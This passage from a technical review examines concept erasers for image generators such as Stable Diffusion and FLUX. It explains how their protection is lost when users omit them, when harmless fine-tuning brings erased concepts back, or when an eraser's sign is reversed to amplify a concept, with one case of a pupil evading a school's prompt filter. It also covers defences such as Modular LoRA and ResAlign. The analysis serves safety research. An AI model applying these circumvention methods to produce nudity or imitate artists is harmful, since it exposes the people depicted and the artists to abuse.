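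Withdrawing W0 afterwards does little. In August 2024 Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, calling this a planned retirement of unmaintained research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thorn found no similar removal on other platforms that hosted the model, such as GitHub and CivitAI. Nine days after Runway removed the model, a community account updated its own copy on Hugging Face, and the site's counter has shown 2.36 million downloads for that copy. Something similar happened in 2025, when CivitAI banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the banned files and upload them to Hugging Face.

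If W0 has never been public, more of the claim holds. The recipient has only the sum W0 + ΔW and so cannot leave the eraser out. How much protection this gives depends on how easily evasive prompts or further training bring the concept back.

Two further conditions apply. First, there must be no other public model that can draw the concept well enough for the user's purpose. If a dozen open models can already imitate a painter's style, the painter gains little when one developer withholds another.

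Second, the original version of the edited part must not be public. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) introduces an eraser that changes only the first block of the CLIP text encoder. Because many generators share this encoder, the same edit works on FLUX and on models with LoRAs attached without further training, which is convenient for a developer who maintains several models. But the original CLIP encoder is also public, so users could still get the unedited part even if the developer kept the rest of the generator's original weights private.

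More recent papers still rely on ESD's argument. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, call safeguards outside the weights superficial because users with access to the weights or code can often circumvent them. They edit the weights instead, but they test this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where users can circumvent the edit by keeping the original file. *TEA* likewise describes such edits as persistent, which is true of the edited file, but users may also have an unedited one. *ActErase* (2026), by contrast, presents a plug-and-play method that replaces some of the network's internal activations during generation, and calls it a new paradigm for safe image generation. Chen and colleagues' objection applies in full to this method when the user runs the software.

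### Filtering tested in open and closed models

A developer could avoid having an unedited original by never training on the concept. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data would prevent a model from generating abuse images. For legal and ethical reasons they used a harmless stand-in, children wearing glasses.

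They first tried more than 20 automatic ways to detect children in a dataset. The best found 94% of them, which would still leave millions of pictures of children in the billion-image datasets that developers commonly use. They then trained generators from scratch on filtered data and asked human raters to judge the results. After filtering, it took only a few more attempts to generate the stand-in, although the people in the pictures looked several years older. Further training reduced even that difference.

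Creţu and colleagues also simulated a perfect training-data filter using Stable Diffusion 1.4, which predates the Pokémon character Sprigatito and so cannot have been trained on pictures of it. Prompts alone never produced the character in their trials. After further training on pictures of it, the model drew it wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models, whose weights stay with the provider, and none to open ones, even if the filter is perfect.

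Their definition of security explains why the two cases differ. Let t₁ be the time an adversary needs to alter the model, t₂ the time to generate and check one picture, and Q the number of attempts needed to succeed with probability α. The defence holds against that adversary if

t₁ + t₂Q ≥ t_max

where t_max is a period the developer considers long enough, such as 20 years. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, Q is the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α. Closed models need a very large Q. Open models need a t₁ close to t_max, so that altering the model takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. Existing methods of alteration take less than an hour.

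When a user omits an optional eraser, t₁ is zero and r is the base model's rate. The 2023 nudity counts give a rough idea of the difference, with r = 796/4,703 = 0.169 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 134/4,703 = 0.028 after ESD. At these rates, a person drawing random I2P prompts needs 17 attempts with the original model, or 104 with the edited one, for a 95% chance of at least one picture with exposed body parts. A stronger eraser would raise the 104, but someone who leaves it out would still need 17.

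Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence has limits. The study used children wearing glasses as a stand-in for a more complex concept, and models may behave differently on the two. It also tested filtering alone, whereas a hosted service would normally combine it with other safeguards, so how much filtering would add to them is still unknown. The conclusion is firmer for open weights, because the perfect-filter test shows that a model can acquire a concept even when its original training data contained no examples of it.

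Filtering also affected harmless pictures, as it had in version 2.0. Playgrounds became harder to generate on one of the two datasets, and the women in pictures of mothers looked older on both.

### Who still benefits from an optional eraser

An eraser that is only 83% effective is still useful to people who want to avoid the erased content. At the rates above, someone who generates ten pictures from I2P prompts has an 84% chance of seeing exposed body parts at least once with the original model, and a 25% chance after erasure. The risk in everyday use is lower because I2P prompts are unusually likely to produce nudity, but many of them never mention it, so users can get it without asking for it.

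A school can also benefit from an eraser. Microsoft's *Stable Diffusion 2.1* page lists educational tools among the model's intended uses. If the school runs the generator on its own machines and controls the settings, the eraser restricts pupils just as it restricts users of a hosted service. It has no effect on a pupil who runs the base model at home.

App developers are in a similar position to the school. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the fast.ai forum, a developer whose Twitter bot posted generated pictures wanted to use the safety checker with version 2.0. It seemed to be off by default, and the developer couldn't find documentation on adding it back. A well-documented eraser, loaded by default, would suit developers like this one, who want a safeguard but lack a working one with clear instructions. It would also cover users who never look at the settings.

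*EraseFlow* (2025) lists content moderation, personalisation and copyright protection as uses for its erasure method, and warns that people could also use erasure to suppress culturally significant content. When the weights are open and the eraser is optional, users who object to what it removes can leave it out, but so can users who want to imitate a living painter or make sexual pictures of a real person without consent. The painter and the person depicted, who have the most to lose, have no say in whether the eraser is loaded.

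## When users train and load their own adapters

Users who keep the eraser loaded can still lose its protection by accident. Many people train a generator further on their own pictures to teach it a drawing style, a pet or a product. This training can bring back an erased concept, which is called relapse, even when every training picture is harmless. Affected users often wanted the safeguard and assume they still have it.

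### How harmless pictures undo an eraser

Suppose a user trains a LoRA while the eraser is loaded. Each layer then uses

W = W0 + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

where ΔW_safe is the eraser's change and ΔW_ft is the user's. Training adjusts only ΔW_ft, and its sole aim is to predict the noise in the user's pictures more accurately. If the eraser slightly disturbs those pictures too, it adds to the prediction error. One way for ΔW_ft to remove that error is to cancel the eraser.

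The small layer from the first section shows how this can happen. Its base weights are [[2, 0], [1, 1]] and the eraser's change is [[−1, 0], [0, 0]]. Suppose a harmless training picture gives the input (0.2, 0), for which the base weights produce the correct output, (0.4, 0.2). With the eraser loaded, the output is (0.2, 0.2). Training corrects this by raising the top-left entry from 1 back to 2, so ΔW_ft becomes [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which exactly cancels the eraser's change. The forbidden input (1, 2) then gives (2, 3), the same output as without the eraser.

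Let a be the picture's value on the input that the eraser acts on, here 0.2. With squared error and a step size λ, each training step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − 2λa². Halving a makes the relapse about four times slower, but in this layer only an a of exactly 0 prevents it. A real generator has many other weights that could reduce the same error, so this calculation shows that relapse is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

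### Nudity returns after training on cartoons

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured relapse on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two nudity erasers they trained as LoRAs. One used ESD's target. The other used SDD, which trains the model to treat the concept's name as an empty prompt. SDD's target is the same as ESD's with η = 0.

With an eraser in place, the researchers trained a user adapter for 5,000 steps on cartoon-style pictures from one of three sources: Pokémon, the manga series Naruto, or the website Danbooru, which supplied 1,000 illustrations. They checked every picture by hand and excluded any with openly exposed body parts, although some from Danbooru were mildly suggestive. They then generated images from four sets of prompts, two explicit and two subtler, and used an automatic detector to find exposed body parts. The table gives the percentage of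 images in which the detector found any.

| Eraser during the user's training | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eraser at any stage | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| ESD, left attached | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| ESD, detached and then reattached | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| SDD, left attached | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 | 29.1 |
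| SDD, detached and then reattached | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

With the eraser left attached, the rate rose from 4.5% to an average of 17.1% for ESD and from 3.7% to 29.1% for SDD. Both erasers still had some effect. Compared with the model that never had an eraser, ESD removed 92% of the nudity before the user's training and 66% after it. For SDD, the figure fell from 93% to 43%. (A breakdown by prompt set in the supplement implies 27.8% for ESD on Danbooru instead of 25.3%, which would raise ESD's average to 17.9%.)

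Danbooru caused the most relapse, as expected if pictures closer to the erased concept undo the eraser faster. But even the Pokémon set, which contains no people, raised SDD's rate to 21.3%. Kim and colleagues disregard small differences because the detector sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for breasts, but the increases in the table are much larger.

Images saved every 200 steps support the idea that the user's adapter learns to reverse the eraser. Nudity returned early, while the cartoon style took longer to appear. Subtracting the user's adapter from the base weights, instead of adding it, made nudity less common, which also supports this idea. With only a few training pictures, relapse came early and then receded as the model began to reproduce those pictures. Larger training sets led to more unsafe images over long training.

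Other erased concepts also came back. For an ESD eraser aimed at violence and other harmful content, the share of images a classifier labeled inappropriate rose from 41.4% to 66.6%. The evidence for Van Gogh's style is less clear. The similarity between the images and the titles of his paintings rose from 0.171 to 0.199, compared with 0.313 for the unmodified model. Kim and colleagues say that his style visibly returned and that the score understates this because the cartoon training simplified the pictures.

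### Detaching the eraser during training

Kim and colleagues' remedy, which they call Modular LoRA, depends on the eraser being a separate file. The operator detaches the eraser, trains the user's adapter on the base weights alone, and reattaches the eraser before generating images:

W = W0 + ΔW_safe + ΔW*_ft

The asterisk marks an adapter trained without the eraser attached. In the small layer, the base weights already give the correct output for the harmless picture, so training leaves the top-left entry at 2. When the operator reattaches the eraser, that entry drops to 1.

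Modular LoRA kept the average nudity rate at 6.1% for ESD and 1.8% for SDD. SDD's rate was lower than before the user's training, perhaps because cartoon pictures contain somewhat less nudity. The base model's drop from 56.5% to 50.8% suggests this. ESD was only partly protected, as its rate on Danbooru still rose from 4.5% to 8.5%. Modular LoRA also limited the other relapses, with 48.7% of images judged inappropriate in the test of harmful content and a similarity of 0.165 in the Van Gogh test. The adapters learned their new subjects about as well as with ordinary training.

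Being able to remove the eraser for training improves safety, provided someone reattaches it afterwards. A company that sells training as a service can do this reliably because it runs the training on its own machines and never gives the user a version without the eraser. Kim and colleagues consider such companies and also well-meaning users who don't know that training can weaken a safeguard. They exclude deliberate misuse of open weights because nobody can control how people train a model they have downloaded.

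Hobbyists who train adapters at home have to reattach the eraser themselves. Their software could do this by default, but the adapter file they share doesn't include the eraser, so anyone who downloads the file has to load the eraser separately.

### Adapters trained with an eraser and run without it

Training an adapter the ordinary way, with the eraser attached, can make it more likely to produce harmful images when someone later loads it without the eraser. Kim and colleagues showed this with DreamBooth, a method that teaches a generator a particular object from a few photographs. They trained two adapters on five photographs of sneakers, one with the eraser attached and one without it. They then loaded each adapter on the base weights, with no eraser, and entered an explicit prompt that mentioned the sneakers. The adapter trained with the eraser produced harmful images 62% of the time,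 compared with 32% for the other.

The small layer shows how this could happen. Training with the eraser attached produced the adapter ΔW_ft = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which cancels the eraser. Without the eraser, the same adapter raises the top-left entry of the base weights from 2 to 3. The forbidden input (1, 2) then gives (3, 3), the same output as when an operator negates the eraser.

The DreamBooth comparison uses one object and one prompt, so it is weak evidence that the rate generally doubles, but the increase is consistent with the earlier results. People share adapters without saying what was loaded during training, so a user who downloads a sneaker adapter could get more nudity than the base model would produce. If a hosted service uses a similar eraser and accepts uploads, the same file could also weaken the service's eraser, even if the uploader didn't intend it to.

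Kim and colleagues also report that training a safety-tuned model on photographs of one person's face could lead it to produce nude images of that person. They withheld the results for ethical reasons, so readers have no figures to assess. If the effect is common, it matters a great deal, because many people use DreamBooth to make portraits.

### What makes relapse more or less likely

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on four tasks: erasing 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object, and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. After erasure, they trained each model further on harmless pictures of the same general kind. For the celebrity task, they used 250 pictures of ten celebrities who had not been erased. In most cases they trained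 a LoRA for 1,000 steps.

The erased concepts often returned almost completely. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a face detector recognised the erased celebrities in 14% of pictures after ESD and in 95% after the further training. For erased objects, the detection rate after ESD rose from 19% to 99% with further training. These increases are larger than those in Kim and colleagues' cartoon tests, possibly because the training pictures were more similar to what the eraser had removed. The tests also used different erased concepts and detectors, so they can't show whether this explanation is right. Iron Man returned less often, in at most 37% of pictures with any of the methods.

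How well erasure survived further training depended heavily on the method. Unified concept editing (UCE) calculates its change to the weights with a formula rather than by gradual training. Its recognition rate for erased celebrities rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%, even though Suriyakumar and colleagues let the further training change all the model's weights. MACE, which combines a formula with LoRA training, fell in between, rising from 4% to 39%. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE lasts because it redirects a name to a broader idea such as "a person". That works for concepts tied to particular words but less well for diffuse ones. UCE's rate for unsafe content rose only from 65% to 67%, but because it was still 65% after erasure, further training had little to undo.

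Erasing more concepts at once made relapse worse for ESD but had no clear effect on the other six methods. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, only 20 training steps on 250 pictures brought some of them back. In fewer than 1% of cases, an erased object also appeared when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in a picture of an aeroplane.

Neither Suriyakumar and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested SPM. Its anchoring might help, because an eraser that leaves harmless pictures unchanged gives later training less to correct. An experiment would have to confirm this.

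To explain relapse, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified generator that consists of a single matrix W. It receives a picture x₀ mixed with noise ε,

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε

and has to return the noise. They represent erasure by setting W to zero along the concept's directions, and conclude that some relapse is inevitable whenever the training updates overlap with those directions, however slightly. But in this model relapse needs no overlap at all. Along every erased direction, the gradient of the squared error is −2√(1 − α_t) whatever pictures the user trains on, because the added noise covers all directions. The model therefore can't show that overlap is what causes relapse in real generators. Suriyakumar and colleagues say themselves that their analysis may not extend beyond linear models.

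The experimental finding is better supported because several groups have reached it independently. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) trained erased models on ten concepts one after another and also described erasure as unstable. According to the paper's supplement, they ran this training for objects, Van Gogh's style, celebrities and sexual content.

### Erasers trained to survive further training

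Modular LoRA needs an eraser that the operator can detach. A developer who distributes only edited weights has to make the erasure itself more durable. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, try to do this with a method called ResAlign. While training the eraser, they repeatedly simulate what a user might do next and penalise any recovery of the concept. Their objective is to minimise

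L_harm(θ) + αR(θ) + β[L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

where θ stands for the model's weights and θ_FT for the weights after the simulated training. L_harm falls as the model gets worse at reproducing a set of explicit pictures, R penalises changes to ordinary pictures, and the term in square brackets measures the recovery. Unlike ESD, ResAlign therefore needs examples of the content it removes.

The difficult part is working out how a change to θ affects θ_FT, since the user's training may take many steps. Li and colleagues treat that training as a search for weights θ′ that suit the user's pictures but stay close to the starting point:

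L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

Here L_FT is the error on the user's pictures and γ sets how far the weights may move. At the minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition gives

dθ_FT/dθ = (I + γH)⁻¹

where H contains the second derivatives of L_FT. For a single weight with γ = 1 and a second derivative of 3, the result is 1/4, so three quarters of any change that the eraser makes to that weight disappears during the user's training. If the second derivative is 0, the whole change survives. This calculation steers the eraser towards changes that users are unlikely to reverse. Li and colleagues approximate the result in five quick iterations, and the whole training takes about one GPU-hour.

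Varying the simulated user's pictures, learning rate, number of steps and training method provides most of the benefit. In one test, the rate of sexual images after further training was 22.7% without simulation and 18.3% with a single fixed simulation. It fell to 3.2% when the simulated pictures varied, and to 1.9% when the training settings varied too.

In the main comparison, each erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on harmless pictures for 200 steps and then tested on sexual prompts from I2P. The unmodified model produced images with nudity 36.0% of the time. ESD's rate rose from 6.8% to 16.6% after training on DreamBench++ and to 22.1% after training on DiffusionDB. ResAlign's rate rose from 0.14% to 1.9% and 6.9%, respectively, so even its higher rate was about the same as ESD's before the training. On a separate set of unsafe prompts with a different classifier, the gap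 after training on DiffusionDB was smaller, with ResAlign at 5.5% and ESD at 8.2%.

ResAlign also kept the nudity rate low after popular methods of personalisation. The rate was 0.2% after DreamBooth training on pictures of a dog and 0.3% after LoRA training on Pokémon, against 36% and 33% for the unmodified model with the same training. Kim and colleagues' Modular LoRA also had low rates after training on Pokémon, at 2.5% and 1.5%, but they used different prompts, so we can't tell from these figures which remedy works better.

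Some of ResAlign's strength comes from its harsh erasure, which can produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures in response to sexual or related prompts. When Li and colleagues replaced L_harm with ESD's gentler target, the rate was 6.1% before further training and 8.2% and 11.8% after it. That rise is still smaller than plain ESD's, although this test used LoRA training and the main comparison trained all the weights.

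Other researchers have pursued the same goal. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces an eraser designed so that a model retrained on the forbidden concept also loses harmless abilities. In Li and colleagues' tests with harmless pictures, this eraser's rates after training were 11.3% and 15.2%, well above ResAlign's. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack that reverses existing erasers by retraining, and a new eraser that resists the attack better.

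None of these methods erases a concept permanently. When Li and colleagues mixed explicit pictures into the user's training set, ResAlign's rate rose with their share but stayed below the other methods' rates. They consider perfect resistance to harmful training data very difficult and perhaps impossible, because a determined user can teach the model the concept again as something new. ResAlign is therefore most useful to people who want an erased model to stay erased while they adapt it.

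### Results on newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Suriyakumar and colleagues repeated part of their work on version 2.1 with three of their seven methods. Relapse after ESD was again severe, with recognition of erased celebrities rising from 29% to 93% and the rate of unsafe content from 16% to 78%, although Iron Man did not return. UCE again protected against the return of celebrities.

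Li and colleagues applied ResAlign to Stable Diffusion 2.0, the larger SDXL, and two community models, AnythingXL and PonyDiffusion. After LoRA training on harmless pictures, nudity rates were between 3.1% and 8.7%. They report no results for other erasers on these models, so the results show that ResAlign also works on them but not how much better it is than other erasers.

Kim and colleagues tested Modular LoRA only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also trained the newer FLUX.1 dev on Pokémon pictures, after which its images contained more nudity. When they asked it for signed portraits, the share with signatures rose from 3% to 25%, although the training pictures had no signatures. The experiment shows that harmless training can change what FLUX draws. It does not show whether the training reversed a safeguard, because the researchers had not added an eraser to FLUX and its developer has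 not disclosed what safety training it received.

The details may differ on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Ziv and Sharif point out that these models have a different architecture from the first generation of Stable Diffusion, on which researchers designed and tested most erasers. On the newer models, UCE has to edit the layers that first process the prompt instead of the cross-attention layers. Suriyakumar and colleagues think UCE may resist relapse because it edits only the cross-attention layers, so its resistance needs to be tested again on the newer models.

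## Reversing the sign of an eraser

When Kim and colleagues trained a sneaker adapter with an eraser attached, the adapter apparently learned the eraser's change with the opposite sign. Anyone with the eraser file can get that reversed change without training by loading the file at s = −1. In the small layer from the first section, this raised the unwanted coordinate from 2 to 3. A similar calculation on the noise prediction estimates the effect on a whole generator.

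### Why negation amplifies

In the base model, Van Gogh's name changes the prediction by d = ε(c) − ε(∅), so the prediction for his name is ε(∅) + d. With an ESD eraser for his style loaded at s = 1, the prediction becomes ε(∅) − ηd if training reached its target. The eraser therefore shifts the prediction by −(1 + η)d.

Now make two assumptions: the shift is proportional to s, and the prediction for the empty prompt stays where it was. Then

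ε_s(c) = ε(∅) + [1 − s(1 + η)]d

The table uses η = 1 and the numbers from the first section, ε(∅) = 0.2 and ε(c) = 0.5, so d = 0.3.

| Scale s | Coefficient of d | Prediction for the name | Guided prediction at g = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.1 | −2.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.1 | 6.95 |

At half strength (s = 0.5), Van Gogh's name has the same effect as an empty prompt. With the sign reversed (s = −1), his name contributes three times as much as it does in the base model. The same calculation applies to later erasers that share ESD's training target.

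The coefficient at s = −1 is 2 + η, so negating a stronger eraser should amplify the concept more. *Obliviate* (2026), which erases concepts from non-diffusion image generators, found that η between 2 and 3 best balanced erasure and picture quality on one of them. If the same arithmetic held there, negation would give a coefficient of 4 to 5. A developer can't prevent this by publishing a weaker eraser, because the coefficient depends only on the product s(1 + η) and the user chooses s. For example, an eraser with η = 0 reaches a coefficient of 3 at s = −2, the same as one with η = 1 at s = −1.

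For positive scales, the formula fits *Concept Sliders*, where Gandikota and colleagues write that raising the scale strengthens an edit just as retraining with a larger η does. Doubling the scale of an eraser trained at η = 1 gives a coefficient of −3, the same as an eraser trained at η = 3 has at normal scale.

If the prompt is only Van Gogh's name, users can get the same effect as negating the eraser by raising the guidance setting. The negated eraser at g = 7.5 adds 7.5 × 3d = 22.5d to ε(∅), exactly what the base model adds at g = 22.5. The two methods differ on longer prompts. With "a harbour at dusk in the style of Van Gogh", more guidance exaggerates the harbour, the dusk and the style, whereas the negated eraser should mostly exaggerate the style.

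Some erasers redirect a concept to a specific surrogate instead of the empty prompt. Lyu and colleagues, for example, redirected Wonder Woman to Gal Gadot. Negating that eraser should exaggerate whatever distinguishes the character from the actress, presumably the costume.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The weights change in proportion to s, but the prediction need not. Each altered layer passes altered features to the next, and the attention layers do not respond to their inputs in a straight line. Let F(s) be the shift in the prediction at scale s. Any such function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign with s, and an even part, which doesn't. If E is the even part at s = 1, then

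F(−1) = −F(1) + 2E

In the numerical example, −F(1) = 0.6. With E = 0, negating the eraser raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1.1, as in the table. With E = −0.1, the prediction rises only to 0.9, and with E = −0.3 it stays at 0.5, the same as without the eraser. ESD's training constrains only F(1), so E could take almost any value.

Adapters meant to work in both directions are trained in both. For sliders based on pairs of pictures, Gandikota and colleagues train the adapter at a positive scale on one picture and at a negative scale on the other. Moving one of these sliders through its range made the eyes in generated faces 2.75 times as large on average. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) presents an adapter whose sign switches the lights in a picture on or off, and its method also uses both +s and −s. These adapters show that sign can be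 a reliable control, but they are weaker evidence about an eraser trained only at s = 1.

The assumption about the empty prompt can also fail. If negation moves the empty-prompt prediction by d as well, guidance subtracts some of the added style, and the guided prediction contains 16d instead of 22.5d. If the empty-prompt prediction moves by the full 2d, the guided prediction contains 9.5d, not far above the base model's 7.5d, but some of Van Gogh's style is then present even when the prompt is empty. A negated broad eraser may therefore amplify a named concept less but add more of it to unrelated pictures. ESD-u, the broader variant, seems more likely to behave this way than ESD-x.

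Large coefficients also push the model's predictions outside the range covered in training. As the coefficient grows, the picture would probably show heavier brushstrokes and more swirls at first and eventually be ruined, but the formula doesn't predict when that happens.

### Erasers made by subtracting a concept adapter

With ESD, the concept-producing direction is a by-product. Other erasers start from it. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, first train a generator to produce the unwanted concept and then subtract what the training changed. If θ_pre stands for the original weights and θ_ft for the weights after training, the difference is a task vector:

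τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

The erased model has the weights θ_pre − ατ, where α sets the strength. The technique began with classifiers and language models. *NegMerge* (2024) gives the example of a CLIP model trained further on pictures of cars. Subtracting the resulting vector from the original CLIP makes it worse at recognising cars but barely changes its accuracy on a general set of pictures.

Written as an adapter, a task-vector eraser is ΔW = −ατ, where τ = θ_ft − θ_pre. Loading it at scale s = −1/α, which is plain negation when α = 1, gives exactly θ_ft, the weights of a model that somebody deliberately trained to draw the concept. This needs no assumption about linearity. ESD is trained to erase at s = 1, so negating it is an extrapolation, whereas a task vector comes from training the model to draw the concept, so the erasure is the extrapolation.

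Pham and colleagues chose this method because it does not depend on the wording of the prompt. They searched for vectors that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce Van Gogh's style when used as prompts, at various distances from the vector for his name. After ESD, vectors close to the name no longer produced the style, but many distant ones still did.

They then compared the two approaches on a model small enough to search thoroughly, a generator of handwritten digits whose prompt is a list of eight numbers. To erase the digit 0, they trained one version to draw the other nine digits when asked for a 0. For the other version, they made a task vector by training the model to draw only 0s, without using the prompt, and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. They tried every prompt on grids of different sizes, where three values per number gives 3⁸ = 6,561 prompts, and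 recorded the prompt that most often produced a 0. The first version still drew 0s with high probability for some prompts. The task vector lowered that probability at every grid size tested.

α is hard to choose. If it is too small, the concept survives, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at everything else. Pham and colleagues find many different prompt vectors that all produce the concept, then use the whole set to tune α and choose which weights to edit. This is a sensible way to make an eraser robust, but the negated file is also independent of the prompt, so it should push any picture towards the concept, even when the prompt has nothing to do with it. Anyone who publishes a task-vector eraser as a separate file has in effect also published an adapter for adding the concept, because users can reverse the file's sign.

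*Unmerge* (2026) describes a variant that needs no separate training on the unwanted material. It starts from a model trained on wanted and unwanted data together, identifies the part of the weight change that belongs to the unwanted data, and subtracts it. Adding that part back once only restores the jointly trained model. To get more of the concept than that model had, a user would have to extrapolate, as with ESD.

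### Evidence from negated erasers

The most direct test is in Kim and colleagues' paper. They subtracted an ESD-type nudity eraser from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and entered a mildly suggestive prompt that did not ask for nudity. The resulting pictures were explicit, and a figure shows them, with the exposed parts masked, beside the unmodified model's pictures for the same prompt. They conclude that the eraser had learned to suppress nudity and that its "removal" let the content return. But removing an eraser would give the unmodified model, whereas they subtracted it from a model that never had it. If the subtracted version is more explicit than the unmodified model, the subtraction amplified nudity rather than restoring it.

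The figure shows that negation can produce explicit pictures, but not how often. Comparing them by eye with the unmodified model's pictures is unreliable, because that model often produces nudity without being asked to. In the same paper's supplement, a detector found exposed body parts in 14% of the unmodified model's pictures from a set of clean prompts and in 28% of those from I2P. A few pictures from one prompt can't show how much negation raises these rates. The sneaker comparison comes closest to measuring a rate, but its adapter had also learned sneakers.

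Hobbyists have treated the reverse direction as a feature for years. In *LECO*, a developer known as p1atdev (2023) adapted ESD to train a LoRA, three months after the ESD paper appeared. The documentation describes the tool as "Not only for erasing concepts, but also emphasizing or swapping them". It shows an eraser for Van Gogh's style and another for the Mona Lisa, each at scales of −1, 0 and 1. Each comparison uses one prompt and one starting noise. The documentation also includes comparisons on a Monet landscape and a photograph of a cat to show the effect on other subjects, but it gives no measurements.

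One of the examples, by contrast, is an adapter that adds cat ears to anime characters. According to the documentation, the ears never appear when the scale is negative, which would make the adapter a small task-vector eraser at those scales. However, the settings listed for the sample pictures include only zero and positive scales, so only the developer's statement supports the claim about negative ones.

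For text-based sliders such as age and hair, the main comparison in *Concept Sliders* uses a single positive scale, and sample pictures illustrate the negative direction. The paper reports a figure for the eye slider's whole range, but that slider's training covered both signs. None of these works reports how often a negated eraser produces its concept, or how much more often it does so than the base model.

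Such a test would take little compute. It would run the same prompts and starting noise through the base model and through the negated eraser at several scales, with some prompts that name the concept and some that don't. It would also need to run the base model at higher guidance, because the formula predicts that this gives the same result as the negated eraser when the prompt is only the concept's name. Picture quality would have to be checked too, since a detector may be unreliable on ruined pictures. The most useful comparison for judging the marginal risk would be an ordinary adapter trained on pictures of the concept.

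### How much negation adds

Users who can negate an eraser can also leave it out, and with open weights they can load any other adapter. Negation therefore adds risk only where it lets them do more than they could with the base model and the adapters people already share.

Reversing the sign of an ESD-type eraser probably gives a user little that the base model lacks. Gandikota and colleagues train the eraser without pictures, so its weight change, d, contains only what the base model already computes from the concept's name. If a character was not in the base model's training data, as Sprigatito was not in Stable Diffusion 1.4's, d contains nothing specific to that character for negation to amplify. The same is true of a private individual whose face was not in the training data. An adapter trained on twenty photographs of that person adds information that negation cannot supply.

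Other concepts fall between these extremes because the model has learned them only vaguely. An example is the style of a painter with a few dozen pictures in the training data. Negating the eraser might strengthen a likeness that is faint with an ordinary prompt. But it would exaggerate the model's mistaken associations as well as the correct ones, so the result could be a caricature. An adapter trained on the painter's work would probably imitate the style better.

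Negation can still help a person who wants the concept because, as Kim and colleagues' prompt suggests, it works without naming the concept. This hardly matters on a home computer, where nobody checks prompts, but it does at a school that filters prompts for forbidden words and lets pupils adjust adapter scales. A pupil there could type a harmless prompt and set the nudity eraser's scale below zero. The school can prevent this by fixing the scale, which it has to do anyway to stop pupils setting it to 0. SPM's gate would also weaken the effect when the prompt is unrelated to the concept, provided the pupil can't change the software that computes the gate.

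Reversing an eraser also saves the work of training a concept adapter, which takes pictures, a suitable computer and time. The eraser's developer has already done that work and usually labels the file with the name of what it removes. A public library of erasers for artists who asked for protection from imitation is therefore also a list of those artists, with a file for each that may strengthen their style when its sign is reversed. This makes casual misuse easier, though it gives little to a determined imitator, who could raise the guidance or use an existing style adapter.

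Users who want to generate nudity have even more alternatives to a negated eraser. The adult-content derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Thorn described were trained on new pictures, and negating an eraser trained on text seems unlikely to match them. LECO can also train an adapter to enhance a concept directly, so a user who wants to amplify a concept without using pictures doesn't need an eraser.

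On present evidence, the larger weakness of a text-trained eraser is that users can choose not to load it, and reversing its sign adds modestly to that weakness. The case against publishing is stronger for task-vector erasers, especially those trained on pictures that the base model was not trained on, because the negated file can teach the model something new. A developer who wants to let users load and unload an eraser should prefer one trained from text alone.

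A user might also negate an eraser by accident. Some tools present adapters as two-way sliders, and a user could drag an eraser's scale below zero thinking this means "less of the concept". By the formula, even s = −0.1 gives a coefficient of 1.2 at η = 1. A tool that recognises erasers could refuse negative scales by default. This would take the developer very little work and would protect this user, but it would not stop someone who reverses the signs inside the file.

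### Adapters trained to fail at other scales

The protection might be built into the eraser file itself. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes TRAP², a method that trains an adapter to work at s = 1 and fail at other scales. The method is aimed at unauthorised merging, in which people combine adapters from different makers without regard to licences or safety terms. Merging usually rescales each adapter (averaging two of them halves both), so an adapter that fails when rescaled will tend to spoil the combination.

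If L(s) is the average error with the adapter at scale s, training minimises

L(1) − λ · E[w(s)L(s)]

The first term rewards good performance at normal strength, and the second rewards bad performance at scales drawn at random from both sides of 1, excluding a narrow band around 1. The constant λ balances the two terms. The weight w(s) is 1/s by default, which counts small scales more heavily because the adapter has less influence there.

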